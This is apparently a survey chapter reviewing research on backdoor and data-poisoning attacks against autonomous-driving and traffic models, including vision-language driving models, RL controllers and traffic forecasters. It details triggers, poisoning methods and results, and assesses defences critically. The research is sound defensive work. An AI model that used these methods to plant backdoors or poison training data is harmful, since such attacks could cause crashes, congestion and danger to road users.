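A year after BadNets, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested a backdoored driving model in closed loop in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Their attacker downloads a published network, alters it and publishes the altered copy for others to reuse. This attacker can see and change every parameter but has none of the original training data.

The attack has three steps. The attacker first selects neurons in the network that respond easily to the area where the trigger will appear, and adjusts the trigger's pixels until those neurons respond as strongly as possible. The attacker then works backwards from the network's outputs to construct artificial inputs that stand in for the missing training data. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on these inputs, with and without the trigger. For a small driving network of seven layers, the first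 step took about 1 minute, the second about 100 minutes and the third about 2 minutes.

Liu and colleagues retrained a network that steered a car in a simulator made by the online school Udacity, so that it steered slightly right whenever a particular billboard was in view. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1, and they measured error as the sum of squared differences from the correct steering. The error stayed at 0.018 on the original data but was 0.393 with the billboard in view. The simulated car turned right at the billboard and eventually left the track.

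A slight turn was enough because each wrong command moved the car, so the next image showed it already off course. But like the lane-detection trials, this is a demonstration, and Liu and colleagues show the drive in a video and still images without giving a failure rate over repeated runs. Their figures also leave out the original network's error with the billboard in view, which would show how much of the effect came from the billboard alone.

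### Other vehicles as triggers

A trigger can also be the way another vehicle moves. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, present what they believe is the first backdoor for models that predict the paths of road users. Such a model predicts a vehicle's path over the next few seconds from its positions over the last two seconds and a map of the lanes. The trigger is a slightly unusual track driven by the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car. It is meant to make the poisoned model predict a false path for that vehicle, such as a turn towards the self-driving car, which might brake or swerve in response.

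The attacker can add poisoned scenes to the training data but does not know which model the victim will train, so the attacker designs the trigger on a surrogate model, allowing only tracks that a real vehicle could drive. A scene in which a car suddenly veers off a straight road would look suspicious, so the attacker also bends the lanes on the map until the false path looks like normal driving round a curve. According to Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, the trigger track is not directly visible in the finished training data, so existing methods for cleaning suspicious tracks would not find it.

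To make these disguised scenes teach the model the right association, the attacker uses gradient alignment. A gradient gives the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters. Let g_train be the gradient that the training data produces, and g_att the gradient that would directly teach the model to answer the trigger with the false path. The attacker adjusts the bends in the road to minimise

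A = 1 − (g_train · g_att) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_att‖)

A is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training then moves the victim's parameters roughly where the attacker wants them, although the scenes look legitimate. This is one way to approximate the two-level poisoning problem.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also had to adapt the usual measures of success. An urban lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7 metres, which leaves one metre on each side of a centred car. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error on a triggered scene is more than one metre larger than a clean model's error on the same scene. On scenes without the trigger, they count a forecast as correct if poisoning adds less than half a metre to the error.

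The comparison with a clean model matters because altered tracks can also mislead an unpoisoned model. In an evasion attack, Wang and Liu (2025) changed a single live measurement of a surrounding vehicle, such as its sideways speed, and raised the position error of a predictor built on a language model by 29% (*Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*).

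The one-metre threshold is still a loose definition of success. It is based on the room a car has to either side, but ADE and FDE also count errors forwards and backwards. An error above the threshold counts as success even if the forecast looks nothing like the path the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of surrogate and victim models on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Measured by final position, the attack succeeded in 80.3% to 93.1% of triggered scenes. One of the strongest results was against HiVT, the most accurate of the Argoverse models. Its average error rose from 0.66 metres before poisoning to 0.75 metres on clean scenes and 3.67 metres on triggered ones.

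The attack that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call unnoticeable would go unnoticed in only some of the victim models. MMTransformer's error on clean data rose from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56, and TNT's rose from 0.95 to 2.09 in one combination. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would investigate a doubled error. The attack was also easier to notice when the attacker had only half of the training data to work with. Its success rate against HiVT, measured by average error, fell only from 91.1% to 86.1%, but the share of clean forecasts that stayed accurate fell from 95.3% to 83.3%.

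No planner received the false forecasts, so the experiments do not show whether a car would brake or swerve. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned a model that drives, and tested it in closed loop. The model was trained by offline reinforcement learning, so it learned from a fixed collection of recorded situations, actions and rewards instead of by trial and error. The backdoor was meant to make the car crash or stop, whereas backdoors in other controllers are meant to create congestion.

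In Chen and colleagues' main example, the trigger is two cars passing the victim at the same moment, one on each side. They argue that this kind of trigger is more practical on the road than a printed pattern. The attacker's vehicles should avoid collisions and obviously aggressive driving so that the scene looks normal.

The assumed attacker can alter the training dataset but does not know the learning algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest a malicious annotation company, since the makers of large driving datasets do use outside annotators. But annotators usually mark objects in recordings, while this attacker adds whole driving episodes and rewrites the car's actions and rewards. A company that supplies complete driving logs would be better placed to do this.

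Working out by hand where each car must be at each moment would be slow, so the researchers describe the trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Let μᵢ(t, R) mean that vehicle i is inside region R at time t. F stands for "at some time" and G for "at all times" within a window that runs from tₛ to tₑ. The basic statements are:

Reach: F[tₛ, tₑ] μᵢ(t, R)

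Stay: G[tₛ, tₑ] μᵢ(t, R)

Avoid: G[tₛ, tₑ] ¬μᵢ(t, R)

The sign ¬ means "not". The attacker describes two cars passing together by joining two Reach statements, one for each car, with "and". A program then simulates cars that follow simple driving rules and scores how well their paths fit the description. A positive score means the paths satisfy the description. Otherwise, the program changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again.

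Once the program had found suitable manoeuvres, the researchers added them to the training data with a new action for the victim's car, either a sudden left turn or sudden braking. They also attached a high reward to that action. At first the backdoor was too easy to trigger. An agent trained to respond to two passing cars also responded to one, because the two situations look similar in the data.

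Chen and colleagues fixed this with what they call negative training. They added as many near misses as poisoned episodes, and kept the correct driving action in them. On the easiest roads, this cut the agent's failure rate on near misses of the two-car trigger from 100% to zero. However, the near misses tested came from the same vehicle settings as the training examples, so the backdoor might still react to unfamiliar ones.

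The tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 10% of the training data poisoned. On the easiest roads, a clean agent completed all 100 runs, as did the poisoned agents when no trigger appeared. When the two cars passed together, the agent trained to turn left failed every run, and its average reward fell from 368 to 8. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked while another overtook, caused failure in 90% of runs. The attack also worked on agents trained with other algorithms, though the one trained with BCQ failed in only 69% of triggered runs.

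This is much better evidence than a single demonstration drive, but the task is simplified. MetaDrive gives the agent ready-made numbers, such as its speed and the distances to nearby objects, instead of camera images or raw laser scans. A real car would first have to perceive both vehicles and track them well enough to recognise the manoeuvre.

The trigger may also be too common for the backdoor to stay hidden. In recordings of US traffic from 2005 and 2006, Chen and colleagues found that synchronised passes made up 0.13% of all passes, or about one in 770, which they consider rare. If other vehicles pass a test car 100 times a day, a fleet of 100 test cars would encounter about 13 synchronised passes a day. These encounters could expose the backdoor before release, unless the trigger required a closer match than the researchers used in their count.

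Both research teams tried to weaken the poisoning by limiting unusually large gradients during training and adding random noise, which reduces the influence a few odd examples can have on the model. The attack's success rate against HiVT fell only from 91.1% to 88.5%, and the poisoned driving agent still failed every triggered run. Chen and colleagues suggest that their poisoned examples don't produce unusual gradients.

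Smoothing, which evens out abrupt changes in the recorded actions before training, was more successful. On the easiest roads, it cut the failure rate for the sudden-braking backdoor from 100% to 21%. It did not reduce failures for the left-turn backdoor, which the paper attributes to the turn's more complex combination of steering and speed.

### A video forecast with a missing rider

An attacker can also make a planner choose a dangerous path without altering the planner's own training examples. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) did this in *BadDreamer* by poisoning a video world model, which predicts upcoming camera frames from recent ones. This world model, VaViM, passes its internal representation of the future to a planning module, VaVAM.

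The attacker adds poisoned clips to the data used to fine-tune VaViM. Each clip has four frames for the model to see and four for it to predict. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of ordinary nuScenes clips and left the last four unchanged, so the rider is missing from them. The model learns to predict that this kind of rider will vanish. The attacker falsifies no labels, because the last four frames serve as the labels and are unaltered.

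Shuai and colleagues then trained the planning module on genuine driving paths while keeping the poisoned world model fixed. They counted a forecast as corrupted if the rider was missing from all four predicted frames, and a plan as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have yielded.

| Training data for the world model | Rider missing from forecast | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
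| No poison | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The backdoor worked best when the rider was visible in all four input frames, the condition used in the table. When the rider could be missing from some frames, the figure for both failures at 5% poisoning fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. On clean scenes, the poisoned models forecast video and planned paths slightly better than the clean model, by the researchers' measures.

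The backdoor also reacted to things other than its trigger. A rider in blue caused both failures in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. If that happened on the road, the attack would endanger cyclists the attacker did not mean to target, and it would be easier to discover in ordinary testing.

The number of test cases behind these percentages is unclear. An appendix lists 28 validation clips for the attack at 5% poisoning and 14 at 2.5%, but the percentages in the table do not correspond to a whole number of clips out of either total. The test was also open-loop, meaning the planned paths did not move a car, so it does not show how often the system would have recovered as the rider came closer. A vehicle with lidar or a separate object detector might also have stopped for a rider who was missing only from the forecast.

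Shuai and colleagues tested no defence. One possible defence is to search the training clips for objects that disappear from one frame to the next, but this would probably produce false alarms, because passing traffic can hide a real cyclist just as suddenly.

### Driving models that answer in words

Some driving systems use a vision-language model for high-level decisions, such as whether to slow down or change lanes, and conventional software turns those decisions into precise control. Because the model's output is text, researchers can again test an attack by checking for a particular wrong answer, but that answer may not lead to bad driving.

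*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence with real objects. Its attack, BadVLMDriver, assumes that the attacker supplies the finished model to the driving company. The trigger is an everyday object: a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant. The attack is meant to make the model advise the car to brake or accelerate suddenly when that object appears.

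The researchers used an image-editing model to add the object to 3,000 road photographs from nuScenes, and a language model to rewrite the normal driving advice to include the dangerous action. They trained the model on these examples and the 3,000 original photographs with their normal answers, so half of the examples were poisoned. When trained without the originals, the model recommended the dangerous action for at least 96% of ordinary images, much as Chen and colleagues' driving agent overreacted before negative training.

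The backdoor in the LLaVA-1.5 model succeeded in 57.8% to 89.5% of cases on edited photographs, depending on the object and the action. The researchers then tried 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, some of which they had taken themselves. The model advised sudden acceleration for 92% of them. Unlike the cone trigger for lane detection, which lost much of its effect with real objects, the balloon trigger lost none, perhaps because a large pretrained model already recognises balloons in many settings.

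Further training on clean images removed most of the backdoor. With a football as the trigger, 3,000 clean images brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Ni and colleagues consider this defense impractical for companies that depend on outside models, because it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. But a company that runs its own test cars can easily collect 3,000 images, and a buyer would probably fine-tune the model on images from its own roads anyway.

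Later attacks use triggers meant to blend into the street. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines graffiti on a wall with a driving question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. With 2.5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the model output the attacker's text in 75% to 100% of triggered cases. All the reported success rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test set of only about 20 triggered examples.

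The translation accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Averaged over the poisoning rates, graffiti alone succeeded in 30% of cases on the smaller of two models and 11.7% on the larger. Translation alone succeeded in 85% and 95%, and on the larger model it did better than the two triggers together. An attacker who could only add graffiti would therefore achieve little. The attacker would also need to control the language of the question, and in a driverless car the question would normally come from the car's own software.

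Wang and colleagues report that their backdoor improved the model's normal answers and so would escape ordinary performance checks. The evidence for this improvement is mixed. Scores that count short word sequences shared with a reference answer mostly rose, but two other standard measures of similarity to the reference fell on both models tested.

An attacker can also use a backdoor to delay a model's answer without making it wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections of objects such as cars and birds to 10% of the training images. They put a long, irrelevant opening before the correct answers, either a funny story or a notice about updating the model. Reflections are a plausible trigger because they often appear on windows and wet roads.

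Across two models, six kinds of reflection and both openings, the success rate ranged from 0% to 45.8%. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Liu and colleagues infer a dangerous delay from this, but they measured it mainly by word count and did not connect the model to a car. If conventional software handles fast control, the car might be able to brake before the model finishes the longer answer.

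### How much of the driving loop the tests covered

The table lists each attack's best-documented setting. The results are not comparable, because some measure text or predicted positions and others measure what a simulated car did.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Result with the trigger | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard, Liu and colleagues (2018) | A published network, but not its original data | Not applicable | Steering error rises from 0.018 to 0.393; car leaves the track | Yes, simulator |
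| Nearby vehicle's track, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Some training scenes | 5% | Over 1 m of extra error in final position in 80–93% of scenes | No |
| Two-vehicle manoeuvre, Chen and colleagues | Driving episodes, including actions and rewards | 10% | 90–100% of runs fail on the easiest roads (left-turn backdoor) | Yes, simulator |
| Vanishing rider, Shuai and colleagues | Some fine-tuning clips | 5% | Rider missing and plan unsafe in 86.2% of cases | No |
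| Balloon, Ni and colleagues | The whole model | 50% of fine-tuning examples | Advice to accelerate for 92% of real photographs | No |
| Graffiti and translation, Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | 2.5–10% | Attacker's text in 75–100% of cases | No |
| Reflections, Liu and colleagues (2025) | Fine-tuning data | 10% | Long answers in 0–46% of cases | No |

Both closed-loop tests used simulators. Only Chen and colleagues ran enough trials to give a failure rate, and their trials did not use realistic sensor data. The balloon photographs show real objects but no driving.

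Robot-arm researchers have done more work on attacks against models that turn images and instructions into movements. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes two earlier attacks on such models. BadVLA trains the model on poisoned data in simulation, and TrojanRobot adds a separate malicious component to the system. Both depend on synthetic poisoned data and access to the training process.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports an attack that takes over a robot's whole sequence of movements as it reaches for, grasps, carries and places an object. The attack required poisoning only 1% of the training data and worked on four models in simulation, with further trials on a real robot. Defences applied after training only partly suppressed the backdoor and often made the robot worse at its normal tasks. However, the attacker needed full access to the model, and the experiments did not cover unfamiliar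 surroundings or arrangements of objects, both of which a car meets on almost every journey.

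## Attacks on traffic control, traffic forecasting and models trained across many vehicles

A poisoned driving model mainly endangers the car it controls and the people nearby, but a poisoned model that manages or forecasts traffic could delay thousands of drivers who never come near the attacker. Researchers have run the most detailed attacks of this kind in simulation or on stored data, not on a working road network.

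### A traffic-smoothing car that causes jams

Traffic jams can form without an accident or a bottleneck. In an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, drivers started evenly spaced on a circular track and tried to hold the same speed. Small deviations grew until the cars stopped and started in waves. Stern and colleagues, who also used real cars, later showed that a single automated car could remove the waves by controlling its own speed. Other researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a car to do this, and the method also works on more complicated roads.

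Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted a backdoor in a controller of this kind. To their knowledge, nobody had attacked traffic flow this way before. The controller sets the acceleration of one automated car on a simulated 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles, and it observes only that car and the one ahead. At each step of its original training it receives the reward

r = [v\* − D]⁺ / v\* + [c − A]⁺ / c

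Here v\* is the desired speed, D is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the vehicles' speeds and v\*, A is the typical change in their speeds since the last step, and c is the largest change possible in one step. The brackets [ ]⁺ turn negative values into zero. The reward is highest when all vehicles drive steadily at the desired speed. Before the attack, the controller took about 50 seconds to turn stop-and-go traffic into an even flow at 3.8 metres per second.

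The assumed attacker has this trained controller and its data, and supplies a modified version to the user. The attacker records what the controller does in 80,000 ordinary situations, adds 800 situations paired with harmful accelerations, and retrains the controller on the mixture, which gives a poisoning rate of about 1%. The trigger is a specific combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which the attacker can produce by driving the car ahead.

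In the congestion attack, the car ahead slowed to 3.64 m/s, and the automated car braked at 2.1 m/s². Five seconds later, a second trigger made it accelerate again. Stop-and-go waves returned about 20 seconds after that, and some vehicles came to a standstill. The original controller would have accelerated gently at the first trigger, without causing a jam. The waves travel away from where they began, which would make the culprit hard to identify.

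The other attack is meant for insurance fraud. In many countries the driver behind is liable for a rear-end collision, so an attacker in the car ahead could profit from being hit. When the car ahead slowed to about 2.2 metres per second at a gap of 2.17 metres, the backdoored controller made the automated car accelerate, and it hit the car ahead one second later. With the original controller, the automated car braked and avoided the collision. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. The reported speeds imply that the automated car was going roughly 9 km/h faster than the other car at impact, so the likely result is a damaged bumper.

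The attack also caused a crash on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane. The researchers had trained the controller to accelerate at 0.69 m/s² in response to the trigger, but it accelerated at only 0.09 m/s². This still caused a collision because the cars were already so close that the controller needed to brake to avoid one. One lane stopped completely, and stop-and-go waves formed in the other.

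Without a trigger, the backdoored controller on the single-lane ring earned an average total reward of 468.198, about 0.2% less than the original's 469.210. An operator who looked only at traffic flow would be unlikely to notice the difference.

The researchers also chose triggers that resemble ordinary traffic. They measured the resemblance by the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

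where x is a trigger, m is the average of the genuine observations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which genuine traffic varies a lot. For the congestion attack, the central trigger was at a distance of 15.48, well inside the limit of 26.98 that encloses 99% of the genuine data. The crash trigger was closer still, at 8.8.

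Two defences failed to separate the poisoned examples from the genuine ones. The spectral signatures method flags examples whose internal features in the network are statistical outliers, and activation clustering checks whether those features form two distinct groups. A standard score for how well two groups fit the data was 0.75 with the poison and 0.74 without it.

Both defences look for unusual patterns inside the network, but the crash examples are recognisable from the action attached to them, which is to speed up when a much slower car is a little over two metres ahead. A developer could find such examples with a simple calculation of whether the recorded acceleration leads to a collision. The same calculation, running in the car as a separate emergency brake, would probably prevent the crash. The congestion attack would be harder to catch this way, because careful drivers also brake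 at 2.1 m/s².

Other drivers could set off this backdoor by accident, as they could the one that Chen and colleagues triggered with synchronised passes. Sudden slowdowns at close range are rare in smooth traffic on the ring but common on city streets.

Wang and colleagues (2020) also argue that their method would scale to complicated road networks. Training a controller without a backdoor takes more data on a larger network, but they prove that the number of samples needed to describe the trigger region does not grow with the network's size. That number depends on the natural range of quantities such as reaction times and on the error the attacker will tolerate. For small errors, their bound grows with the fifth power of the required precision, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. The proof covers only the description of the trigger, so a larger controller might still need more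 examples to learn the backdoor.

### Few attacks on the training of traffic signals

Training-time attacks on learned signal controllers are scarce, even though signals control every vehicle at a junction and are a more obvious target than a single traffic-smoothing car. In their survey of poisoning in transport, Wang and colleagues found only a limited number of cases involving specific kinds of learning model, including reinforcement learning. Another survey, *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes a backdoor in a congestion-control system, but it targets a car and is triggered by the state of nearby cars. Work on signals has also examined false data injection, for example in *Vulnerability of traffic control system under cyberattacks with falsified data* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2018).

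Techniques for poisoning a signal controller exist. An early attack on reinforcement learning, TrojDRL, adds a trigger to some training observations and raises the reward for the action the attacker wants. For a signal, the trigger might be an odd sequence of detector readings, and the action might be to keep the main road on red. A later attack, BadRL, saves effort by poisoning only the situations that influence training most.

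*SleeperNets* (2024) lets the attacker see a whole training episode before deciding which rewards to change and by how much, whereas earlier attacks changed rewards by a fixed amount while the episode was still running. The change allowed the attack to succeed while poisoning less than 0.05% of the training data. In a signal controller's training, an episode might be a simulated rush hour, and the attacker would need access to the simulator or to the stored results.

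Most such experiments use video games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker decides exactly what the victim observes, according to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026). The paper tested its own backdoor on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and reports that the backdoor consistently did better than earlier attacks. A junction would be harder to attack because other drivers would keep adding vehicles to the trigger pattern. The attacker would have to forge detector readings or choose a trigger that still works when ordinary traffic is mixed in.

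### Poisoning an estimate of queue length

Much of traffic engineering relies on models simpler than neural networks. Engineers fit a line to travel times, or a boundary between two types of vehicle, and restrict the answer to what is physically possible. These restrictions matter a great deal to an attacker, and Wang's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, presents an attack that takes them into account. The work also appeared in a transport journal as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*.

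One target is a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light from the travel times of some of the vehicles passing through. Each of these vehicles reports when it crosses an imaginary line before the junction and another after it. Vehicles that arrive later in a signal cycle wait less, because the queue has begun to clear. The model fits a straight line to the reports from each cycle:

(ŵ, b̂) = the w and b that minimise (1/2n) Σ (b + w·tᵢ − dᵢ)², with ρ₁ ≤ w ≤ ρ₂

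Here tᵢ is the arrival time of vehicle i, dᵢ is its travel time between the two lines, and n is the number of vehicles. The slope w is negative, and the estimated queue length is proportional to −b̂/ŵ, the point where the fitted line reaches zero. The limits ρ₁ and ρ₂ keep the slope within the range of speeds at which real queues clear.

The attacker wants to push this estimate as far as possible from its true value by slightly altering the reported times. The altered reports must still look like real traffic, with vehicles leaving the junction in the order they arrived, for example, and keeping a minimum interval between them. The attack assumes full knowledge of the data and the model, which Wang concedes may be unrealistic but defends as a test of the worst case.

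This attack falls between poisoning and false data injection. It changes the fitted parameters, but the model fits a new line in every signal cycle, so the damage disappears within a minute or two of the last false report. The same mathematics applies to models that keep their fitted parameters longer.

#### Why the usual method fails

Attackers commonly solve the two-level poisoning problem by following a gradient. They work out how a small change in the data alters the fitted parameters, and how those alter the attacker's objective. For a model with one parameter y, one data value x and training loss g, the first of these effects is

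dŷ/dx = −(∂²g/∂y∂x) / (∂²g/∂y²)

The formula works because an unrestricted fit settles where the loss is flat, with ∂g/∂y = 0. If a limit stops the parameter before that point, the loss is not flat at the solution and the formula no longer applies.

In an invented example, the correct line for one signal cycle is d = 40 − 0.8t, in seconds, with arrivals centred on t = 25. It reaches zero at t = 50. The attacker lowers the travel times of early vehicles in the data and raises those of late ones, which flattens the line around its midpoint. If the flattest slope the model allows is −0.6, the attacker can flatten the line to d = 35 − 0.6t, which reaches zero at t = 58.3 and increases the estimated queue by 17%.

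If an attacker ignores the limit and keeps lowering the early travel times, the whole line drops, because its slope cannot change any further. If the average travel time falls by one second, the line becomes d = 34 − 0.6t and reaches zero at t = 56.7, so the attack shortens the queue it was supposed to lengthen. Raising all the travel times by one second would instead have given d = 36 − 0.6t, which reaches zero at t = 60.

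At the moment the slope reaches its limit, the effect of a change in the data depends on its direction, so no single gradient describes it. The dissertation therefore uses the semi-derivative, which measures the effect of a small step in one chosen direction Δ:

DG(x; Δ) = the limit of [G(x + sΔ) − G(x)] / s as s shrinks to zero from above

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, which gives a small example. Suppose two constraints force the fitted parameter to be ŷ = |x|, and the attacker wants to maximise the objective G = x + 2ŷ. G has no gradient at x = 0 because its graph has a corner there. But a step to the right raises G at a rate of 3 and a step to the left raises it at a rate of 1, so the attacker should go right.

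For a real model, the attacker finds the semi-derivative by solving a simpler fitting problem, which replaces the training loss with a quadratic approximation around the current solution and the constraints with linear ones. Constraints that restrict the current solution must continue to hold exactly. Those that it meets exactly but isn't restricted by may stay exact or loosen, and the rest are dropped. The result shows how the fitted parameters would move if the data moved in direction Δ.

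The method requires the fitted solution to be locally unique and to change at a limited rate. Mathematicians call the second property Lipschitz continuity:

|ŷ(x) − ŷ(x̄)| ≤ K · |x − x̄|

Here x̄ is the honest data and K is a fixed number. A small K helps a defender because it limits how far a given amount of tampering can move the model. Wang recommends that engineers design traffic models with this property in mind instead of waiting to detect attacks.

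#### What the attack achieved

In each round of the attack, the attacker calculates the semi-derivative for every report, slightly alters the most influential one, and refits the model. Vehicles at the front and back of the queue had the most influence. At first, the semi-derivative and gradient methods led to the same changes. After the slope reached its limit in the twelfth round, the semi-derivative attack continued to increase the error, though more slowly, while the gradient method sometimes reduced it.

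Robust fitting methods (Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM) did little to undo the damage. They reduce the influence of data points far from the fitted line, but a careful attacker makes small changes that pull the line along with them, so the altered reports end up close to it.

Wang proposed checking the queue estimate against one from loop detectors, which are sensors in the road that send their readings by cable and are harder to tamper with remotely. A program compares the two estimates over three successive signal cycles. If the differences look abnormal, it raises an alarm and uses the detectors' estimate.

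In a simulated junction with a few attacked cycles, the average error of the queue estimate was 18% without this defence and 14% with it. The attack did not cause all of the 18%, because the two kinds of sensor disagreed even when no data had been falsified. The average also covers all cycles, so it understates the effect on the few that the attacker altered. The alarm caught 60% of the attacked cycles, and 42% of its alarms were false. An attempt to identify the vehicles that had sent false reports found only about one in five. The dissertation's abstract describes the defence as effective, but these figures suggest that it is an early prototype.

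The attack's other target is a classifier that distinguishes trucks from passenger cars. It is a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between two classes and tries to leave a wide margin on each side:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, with lᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The label lᵢ is 1 for a truck and −1 for a car, and xᵢ holds two features from the vehicle's satellite-positioning record: how much its acceleration and braking each vary. The number ξᵢ measures how far vehicle i falls short of the margin, and C sets the penalty for this. Here the constraints are part of the model and involve the data that the attacker is altering.

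The unpoisoned classifier relied mostly on acceleration, with weights of −11.2 for acceleration and −2.5 for braking. The attacker wanted it to weigh the two equally. Slightly altering the data for six vehicles was enough, and outlier detectors trained on clean data did not flag the changes. The gradient method stopped making progress after a few rounds because it works only while some vehicles lie exactly on the edge of the margin.

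The attacker could also add invented vehicles instead of altering real ones, which took nine vehicles with the semi-derivative method. Another method, MaxLoss, needed only four, but it gave them values at the extreme edge of the permitted range, where a person looking at the data would probably notice them.

These results show that a few small changes can move the boundary a long way. The effect on traffic is less clear, because the measure of success was the difference between two weights. A classifier that weighs acceleration and braking equally might still identify most trucks correctly.

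### Steering a model towards a chosen target

The attack on the vehicle classifier already had a particular result in mind. Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method and set out conditions under which it succeeds. The attacker chooses a target model y\* and tries to

minimise G(x) = |ŷ(x) − y\*|, with ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ

where ŷ(x) is the model fitted to the altered data x, and δ limits the size of the alteration. The target could be something specific, such as a classifier that takes trucks for bicycles.

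The researchers tested the method on a support vector machine that detects lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The training data came from NGSIM US-101, a public set of vehicle tracks recorded ten times a second. Without poisoning, the weights were −7.64 for sideways speed and −13.34 for distance, and the attacker again wanted to make them equal. The attack achieved this by slightly altering four data points. A gradient attack progressed more slowly and stopped early.

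The paper also proves a guarantee. If G\* is the lowest value of G that the attacker can reach, then each round k satisfies

G(xᵏ⁺¹) − G\* ≤ (1 − σ/L) · (G(xᵏ) − G\*)

The numbers σ and L are lower and upper bounds on how sharply G curves upwards. If L is ten times σ, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining distance, so less than a tenth of the original distance is left after 22 rounds. The target has to be attainable, meaning that some permitted alteration of the data produces it exactly. G\* is then zero, and the fitted model gets as close to the target as the attacker likes.

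One of the theorem's demanding conditions is that G is strongly convex in the data, meaning that it curves upwards by at least σ in every direction in which the data can change. The paper treats this condition as met if the attacker measures distance in the usual squared form. But squared distance is strongly convex in the model's parameters, and the proof requires strong convexity in the data.

A support vector machine appears to violate this condition. Moving a vehicle that lies far from the margin does not change the boundary, so G stays flat in that direction. The proof also assumes that the attacker takes the best step across the whole dataset, but the experiment altered one point at a time. The lane-change attack reached its target, but the theorem does not explain why, and it does not guarantee the same result for other models of the same type.

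The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because training one can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well. The paper leaves that case to future work. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker knows all the training data and can refit the model after each alteration, which is unlikely for someone who controls only a few phones.

### Backdoors in traffic forecasts

Large forecasting models are usually neural networks that predict conditions at hundreds of detectors at once. An attacker may not need to poison them. Poudel and Li (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, attacked such models through their live inputs. A backdoor would let the attacker choose the false forecast in advance. Researchers tried *BackTime* (2024), a backdoor attack on forecasting models, on road-sensor data.

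The training labels for a traffic forecasting model are later readings, so an attacker can insert a trigger into one stretch of readings, such as a slight dip in speed at three detectors, and the desired outcome into the next stretch. The model learns to predict that outcome, such as an empty road, after the dip.

The poisoning rate can be misleading because each reading appears in many training examples. Suppose a detector reports every five minutes for 30 days, giving 8,640 readings, and the model learns to predict each hour from the hour before. Each training example covers 24 consecutive readings, so the month provides 8,617 overlapping examples. An attacker who alters 20 separate one-hour stretches changes 240 readings, or 2.8% of the total. Each stretch overlaps 35 examples, so the attack affects 700 examples, or 8.1%. Two papers could therefore report rates for the same attack that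 differ by a factor of about three, if one counts readings and the other counts examples.

The attacker must also make the trigger appear while the forecaster is in use, either by forging readings or by arranging real vehicles on the road. An attacker who can forge live readings might get a wrong forecast without any backdoor. The backdoor is then worth the extra work only if it needs fewer or smaller forgeries or produces an error more useful to the attacker.

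### Roads as graphs

Many forecasters are graph neural networks, which treat the road network as a set of points joined by links. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks*, survey backdoors in these networks. The points, or nodes, may be vehicles or roadside units, and the links may be roads or radio connections. Each layer of the network updates the description h of a node v by combining it with those of its neighbours u:

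h_v(new) = σ(W · φ(h_v, {h_u}))

The function φ combines the descriptions, for example by averaging them. W holds learned weights, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. After two layers, a node's description depends on nodes up to two links away. An attacker could therefore place a trigger at one detector and affect the forecast for another road with no compromised equipment.

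The trigger can be a feature of a node, such as a speed, or a small group of nodes linked in an unusual way. As with images, the attacker adds the trigger to a share γ of the training graphs and changes their labels to the output the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues describe how this might work at a junction. The attacker adds regular pulses of fictitious traffic to rush-hour training data and relabels the congested road as free-flowing. Later, the attacker reproduces the pulses with forged messages or hacked roadside sensors. The network then classifies the road as free-flowing, the signal gives it less green time, and a queue builds up.

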